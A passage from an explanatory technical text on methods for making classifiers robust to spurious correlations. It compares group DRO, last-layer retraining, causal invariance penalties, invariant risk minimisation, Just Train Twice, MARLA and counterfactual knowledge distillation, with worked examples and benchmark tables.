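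Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has specified. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that there is always some group that, if left out, can fare worse under group DRO than under ordinary training, unless ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In their test on CivilComments, group DRO had labels only for whether comments mentioned black people, but its worst-group accuracy over all the identity groups was still 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training.

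### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies animals by the ground they stand on may still have learned to recognise the animals. Its earlier layers compute many features, and the last layer weights them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) therefore proposes deep feature reweighting, which keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. According to Delzer and Bender, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to give results similar to group DRO's.

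The balanced set should consist of cases the network wasn't trained on. If the network has memorised its training cases, its loss on them is already close to zero, and retraining on them barely changes the last layer. Retraining the last layer also can't add a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

The loss in average accuracy varies widely. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this method with labels for only one attribute. On CivilComments, using labels for whether a comment mentioned black people raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 66.5% and lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to 90.6%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, using labels for the patients' race raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 63.9% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 72.3%.

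### Choosing a penalty from the causal graph

A developer who has recorded the shortcut can also penalise a model for giving different predictions to cases with and without it. The right comparison depends on the causal graph. Veitch and colleagues derive it from counterfactual invariance, which in symbols is

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction and $X(z)$ is the input with the attribute $Z$ set to $z$. Nobody can observe the same review with two different sentiments, so we can't use ordinary data to check directly whether a model meets this requirement, but we can use them to check certain conditions that follow from it.

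Veitch and colleagues divide the input into parts according to their causal relations with the label and the attribute. For example, the label might be the number of readers who found a review helpful, and the attribute might be the reviewer's sentiment. The review's topic may influence the votes without depending on sentiment. Some adjectives may depend on sentiment but have no influence on the votes. Length may depend on sentiment and also influence the votes, if enthusiastic customers write more and readers like detail. A counterfactually invariant model can use only the part of the input that sentiment doesn't affect. If that part is independent of sentiment, the model's predictions must be too.

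The rule for blocked paths then gives the condition for each graph.

- **The label causes the input.** The animal determines the shape in a photograph, and climate or selection links the animal to the ground. Every path from shape to ground passes through the animal, which is not a common effect on any of them. Holding the label fixed blocks them all.
- **The input causes the label, and the label and attribute have a common cause.** The graph might be writing quality → votes ← product type → sentiment. Votes are a common effect, so the path is blocked already, and holding votes fixed would open it.
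- **The input causes the label, and selection links the label to the attribute.** The graph is writing quality → votes → inclusion ← sentiment. Using only the included reviews opens this path, and holding votes fixed blocks it again.

| How the label arises | Source of its correlation with the attribute | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
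| Input causes label | Common cause only | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Input causes label | Selection only | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\mid Y$ means "among cases with the same label". The last row also requires the correlation to be what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious. This means that once we know the attribute and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

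If the attribute $Z$ is sex or race, these conditions are well-known definitions of fairness. $f(X) \perp Z$ is called demographic parity, and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is called equalised odds.

To impose a condition during training, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda$ times the distance between two distributions of predictions. They measure the distance $D$ by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the distributions are the same. For an attribute and a label with two values each, the two penalties are

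$$\text{marginal: } D\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y} D\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

The wrong penalty can make a model less invariant. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time on either ground. Since 97% of the animals on grass are cows, it predicts "cow" for 78% of the photographs with grass and 22% of those with sand. The marginal penalty is large because these rates differ, even though the classifier does not use the ground. Training could reduce this penalty by lowering the score for "cow" whenever there is grass, which would make the prediction depend on the ground. The conditional penalty is zero, because the classifier predicts "cow" for 80% of cows and 20% of camels on both grounds.

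The conditional penalty is the wrong one when helpfulness votes and sentiment have a common cause, such as product type. Suppose all book reviews are positive, all clothing reviews are negative, and half of each are well written. Readers find 90% of the well-written book reviews helpful and 50% of the other book reviews. For clothing reviews, the figures are 50% and 10%. Among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are then well written. The conditional penalty would therefore penalize a model that used only writing quality, while the marginal penalty would not.

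Meeting the right condition still doesn't guarantee invariance. If changing the sentiment raised half of the predictions and lowered the other half, the two distributions of predictions could be identical even though every individual prediction had changed. An unrecorded common cause of the attribute and the input can also make a model that depends on the attribute look independent of it.

### When an invariant model works on new data

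Veitch and colleagues prove that, among counterfactually invariant models, the one with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss on a new distribution, if the new distribution follows the same causal graph and has the same share of each label. The correlation between label and attribute may differ, for instance because the new data contain more books or because a different rule selected the reviews.

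If the label causes the input, this needs no further condition. If the input causes the label, the correlation must be purely spurious and come either from selection alone or from a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, the effects of the common cause and the input on the label must also be additive. They would not be additive if, for example, good writing won votes for books but not for clothes, and a change in the share of books would then change how well writing quality predicts votes.

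The guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant models, and a model that uses the attribute can be better everywhere. Suppose a dye makes a stain visible only in cancerous tissue, and some laboratories don't use the dye. A visible stain then means cancer at every laboratory. But the stain depends on the dye, so a model that must be invariant to the dye can't use the stain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model also has the lowest worst-case loss if the correlation is purely spurious and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label.

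One experiment tested the penalties by training BERT on Amazon reviews in which common words such as "the" had a meaningless suffix that correlated with the star rating. The reviewer's opinion produced the text, so the conditional penalty was the right one. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with that penalty and 2.8% with the best version of the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to stabilize the probabilities also greatly reduced accuracy.

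In other experiments, Veitch and colleagues used sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as a proxy. They made the label disagree with sentiment in 70% of the training reviews, then reversed the correlation in some test sets. When predicting helpfulness votes, the model without a penalty did worse than chance on a test set where label and sentiment agreed 80% of the time. The marginal penalty gave the best accuracy under such shifts, but made the model somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. The conditional penalty worked best for predicting whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing", which influences the text, while the marginal penalty made those predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

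On MNLI, where the requested label influenced the workers' sentences, the conditional penalty also raised worst-group accuracy, but the marginal one didn't. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, which satisfies both conditions but is useless. These experiments all used BERT on text, and Veitch and colleagues chose how strongly the label correlated with the attribute in the reviews. The results support the theory's prediction about which penalty to use, but don't show how much that penalty would help on images or with a newer model.

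### Using several environments

Sometimes nobody has recorded the shortcut, but the data come from several environments, such as hospitals, in which its correlation with the label differs. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features $\Phi(x)$ for which the same final classifier $w$ is best in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

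$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is hard to solve directly, so in practice they fix the classifier at $w = 1$ and penalise any environment in which rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right)$$

In the three-variable model, the prediction from the cause alone has the right scale at any variance of the background factors. The prediction that combines cause and effect has the right scale when that variance is 10, but would have to be multiplied by 0.19 when the variance is 0.1.

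Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, in which a model has to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that classified perfectly by shape would be right 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases.

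| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method lowered accuracy by almost 17 points on familiar data but raised it by 50 points on the reversed data. It could distinguish colour from shape because the log-odds for shape were 1.10 in both environments, while those for colour were 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other, so no single level of confidence in colour suited both.

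Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, for a linear model of the data, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features.

A second shortcut shows why. Suppose a watermark matches the label in 90% of cases in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the colour matches it in 80% and then 90%, and the two cues are independent given the label. A model that only counts how many of the two cues point to "5–9" is then equally reliable in both environments. The cues agree in 74% of cases, and when they do, they are right 97% of the time. If each cue were right only 10% of the time in new data, they would be right about 1% of the time when they agreed. A third environment in which both cues matched the label in 90% of cases would reveal the problem.

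For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can almost satisfy the invariance condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different data. In practice, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariant risk minimisation with other methods and found that none had a clear advantage over carefully tuned ordinary training. Results still depend on the data. With the same partial labels for CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 67.0% for invariant risk minimisation, about the same as for group DRO.

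The theory behind the method also supports using only the causes of a label to predict it. But the core feature often isn't a cause. For example, a shadow on the lung doesn't cause the label when the label comes from a laboratory test. Veitch and colleagues' guarantee covers features that the label causes, but it applies only if someone has recorded the shortcut.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

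A developer with neither group labels nor environments can use the mistakes of an ordinary model as a substitute. Just Train Twice, a method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, first trains a model briefly and collects the set $E$ of training cases it gets wrong. A second model then gives those cases extra weight:

$$\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) \right)$$

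If the first model uses only the ground, $E$ consists of the 300 minority photographs, and $\lambda = 32$ balances them against the other 9,700. The first model has to be weak, because a network that memorises the training set makes no mistakes, so $E$ would be empty. If 2% of the labels in the cow collection were wrong at random, about 40% of the photographs in $E$ would be mislabelled, and training the second model would give them extra weight too.

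Gourabathina and colleagues propose a smaller correction called MARLA. They train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data and run it on the rest. Each held-out case gets a weight based on $p_i$, the probability that the model gives to its correct label:

$$\mu_i \propto e^{\gamma (1 - p_i)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 4, a case with $p_i = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one with $p_i = 0.95$. MARLA then takes the numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its last layer, and finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted cases vary most. Finally, it learns a correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions:

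$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^{\top} V_k^{\top} h(x)$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the directions, and training changes only $A$. With ten directions and two labels, $A$ has 20 numbers, compared with 4,096 weights in the last layer of ResNet50. Restricting the correction seems to help. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.1% with the restricted correction and 82.0% when Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer.

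Both methods have settings, such as $\lambda$ or $\gamma$. The table shows worst-group accuracy when researchers chose these settings without group labels and when they used the labels of all the groups in a validation set.

| | Ordinary | Just Train Twice, no labels | Just Train Twice, labels | MARLA, no labels | MARLA, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
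| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

Without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. Its results with labels come from the original paper, so different code may explain part of the difference between its results with and without labels. With labels, its average accuracy on CelebA was 88.0%, lower than the 95.0% for ordinary training and 95.2% for MARLA.

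Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. MARLA's inventors ran these tests themselves, and several competing methods did far worse than ordinary training, which may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each method. MARLA is also limited because a low $p_i$ can come from a wrong label, and because the correction can't use a feature that the network never learned.

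### Correction with eight minority cases

The Waterbirds and CelebA results come from training sets with dozens to more than a thousand images in the smallest group. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison under much harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut was right in 98% of cases for at least one label. This left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group.

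They used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** detect smiles in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond:** detect blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** detect cancer in tissue from two hospitals, with the colour of the image as the shortcut.
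- **Follicles:** judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

The first four datasets each had a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric version with one. Follicles was a natural dataset of 1,507 images with less extreme groups.

Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 network on each dataset in the ordinary way, then tried to correct it with five methods, including group DRO and retraining the last layer. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates images with the shortcut from images of the same label without it. P-ClArC removes the differences along $v$ before the activations reach the later layers. RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to changes along $v$.

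The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to edit each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. For example, if the model stopped classifying a smiling face as smiling because the edit faded a watermark, the edited image would be added with the label "smiling".

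The table gives each method's accuracy averaged over the groups with equal weight. Methods that needed group labels had the true ones. The last two rows are simple averages of the nine results.

| | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
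| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
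| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine, but the comparison favours it. Bender helped to develop the method. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, so the shortcut had not misled it, and only CFKD received its judgements on thousands of generated images. A developer would need an expert to make those judgements. CFKD also didn't help on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why.

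Delzer and Bender put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage by reusing training images that most of the networks had already memorised. They did this to give every method the same data. The balanced set also had only 32 images on most datasets. Accuracy rose by ten points on Follicles, where the set had 372 images and the network hadn't memorised them all. The small gains elsewhere therefore don't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who had more data and recommended retraining on new cases.

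Settings were hard to choose because each minority group had only two validation images. A symmetric dataset has four minority validation images in total, and a model that is right on half of the minority cases has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four correctly. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 73%. On the asymmetric version of Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but the sixth layer was best on the test images.

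Finding the groups automatically was also unreliable. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, the program that groups similar heatmaps, to label the symmetric version of Smiling, only 20% of the images in one of its minority groups belonged there. For Blond, it produced no usable groups.

### Choosing a method

| What the developer has | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A way to collect or edit cases where the shortcut fails | New or edited data | That the new cases don't share another shortcut |
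| Group labels and hundreds of minority cases | Balancing, then group DRO with strong regularisation | Average accuracy and groups that nobody named |
| A trained model and new, balanced cases | Retraining the last layer | Whether the model has learned the core feature |
| A recorded shortcut and a known causal graph | The penalty that matches the graph | Whether the correlation comes from a common cause or selection |
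| Many environments but no record of the shortcut | Invariant risk minimisation, alongside ordinary training | Accuracy in an environment left out of training |
| Neither group labels nor environments | MARLA or Just Train Twice | Wrong labels among the heavily weighted cases |
| Only a handful of minority cases | CFKD with an expert as teacher, or more data | The edited images |

Whatever the method, the developer should label some minority cases for choosing settings and a separate set for the final test. Cows on sand make up 1.5% of the cow and camel collection, so the developer would have to check about 6,700 random photographs to find 100 of them. Training a small model to recognise sand and checking only the cow photographs it marks is much quicker. Choosing the cows that the first classifier got wrong would also be quick, but it would leave out the minority cases that the classifier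 already gets right and make its worst-group accuracy look lower than it is.
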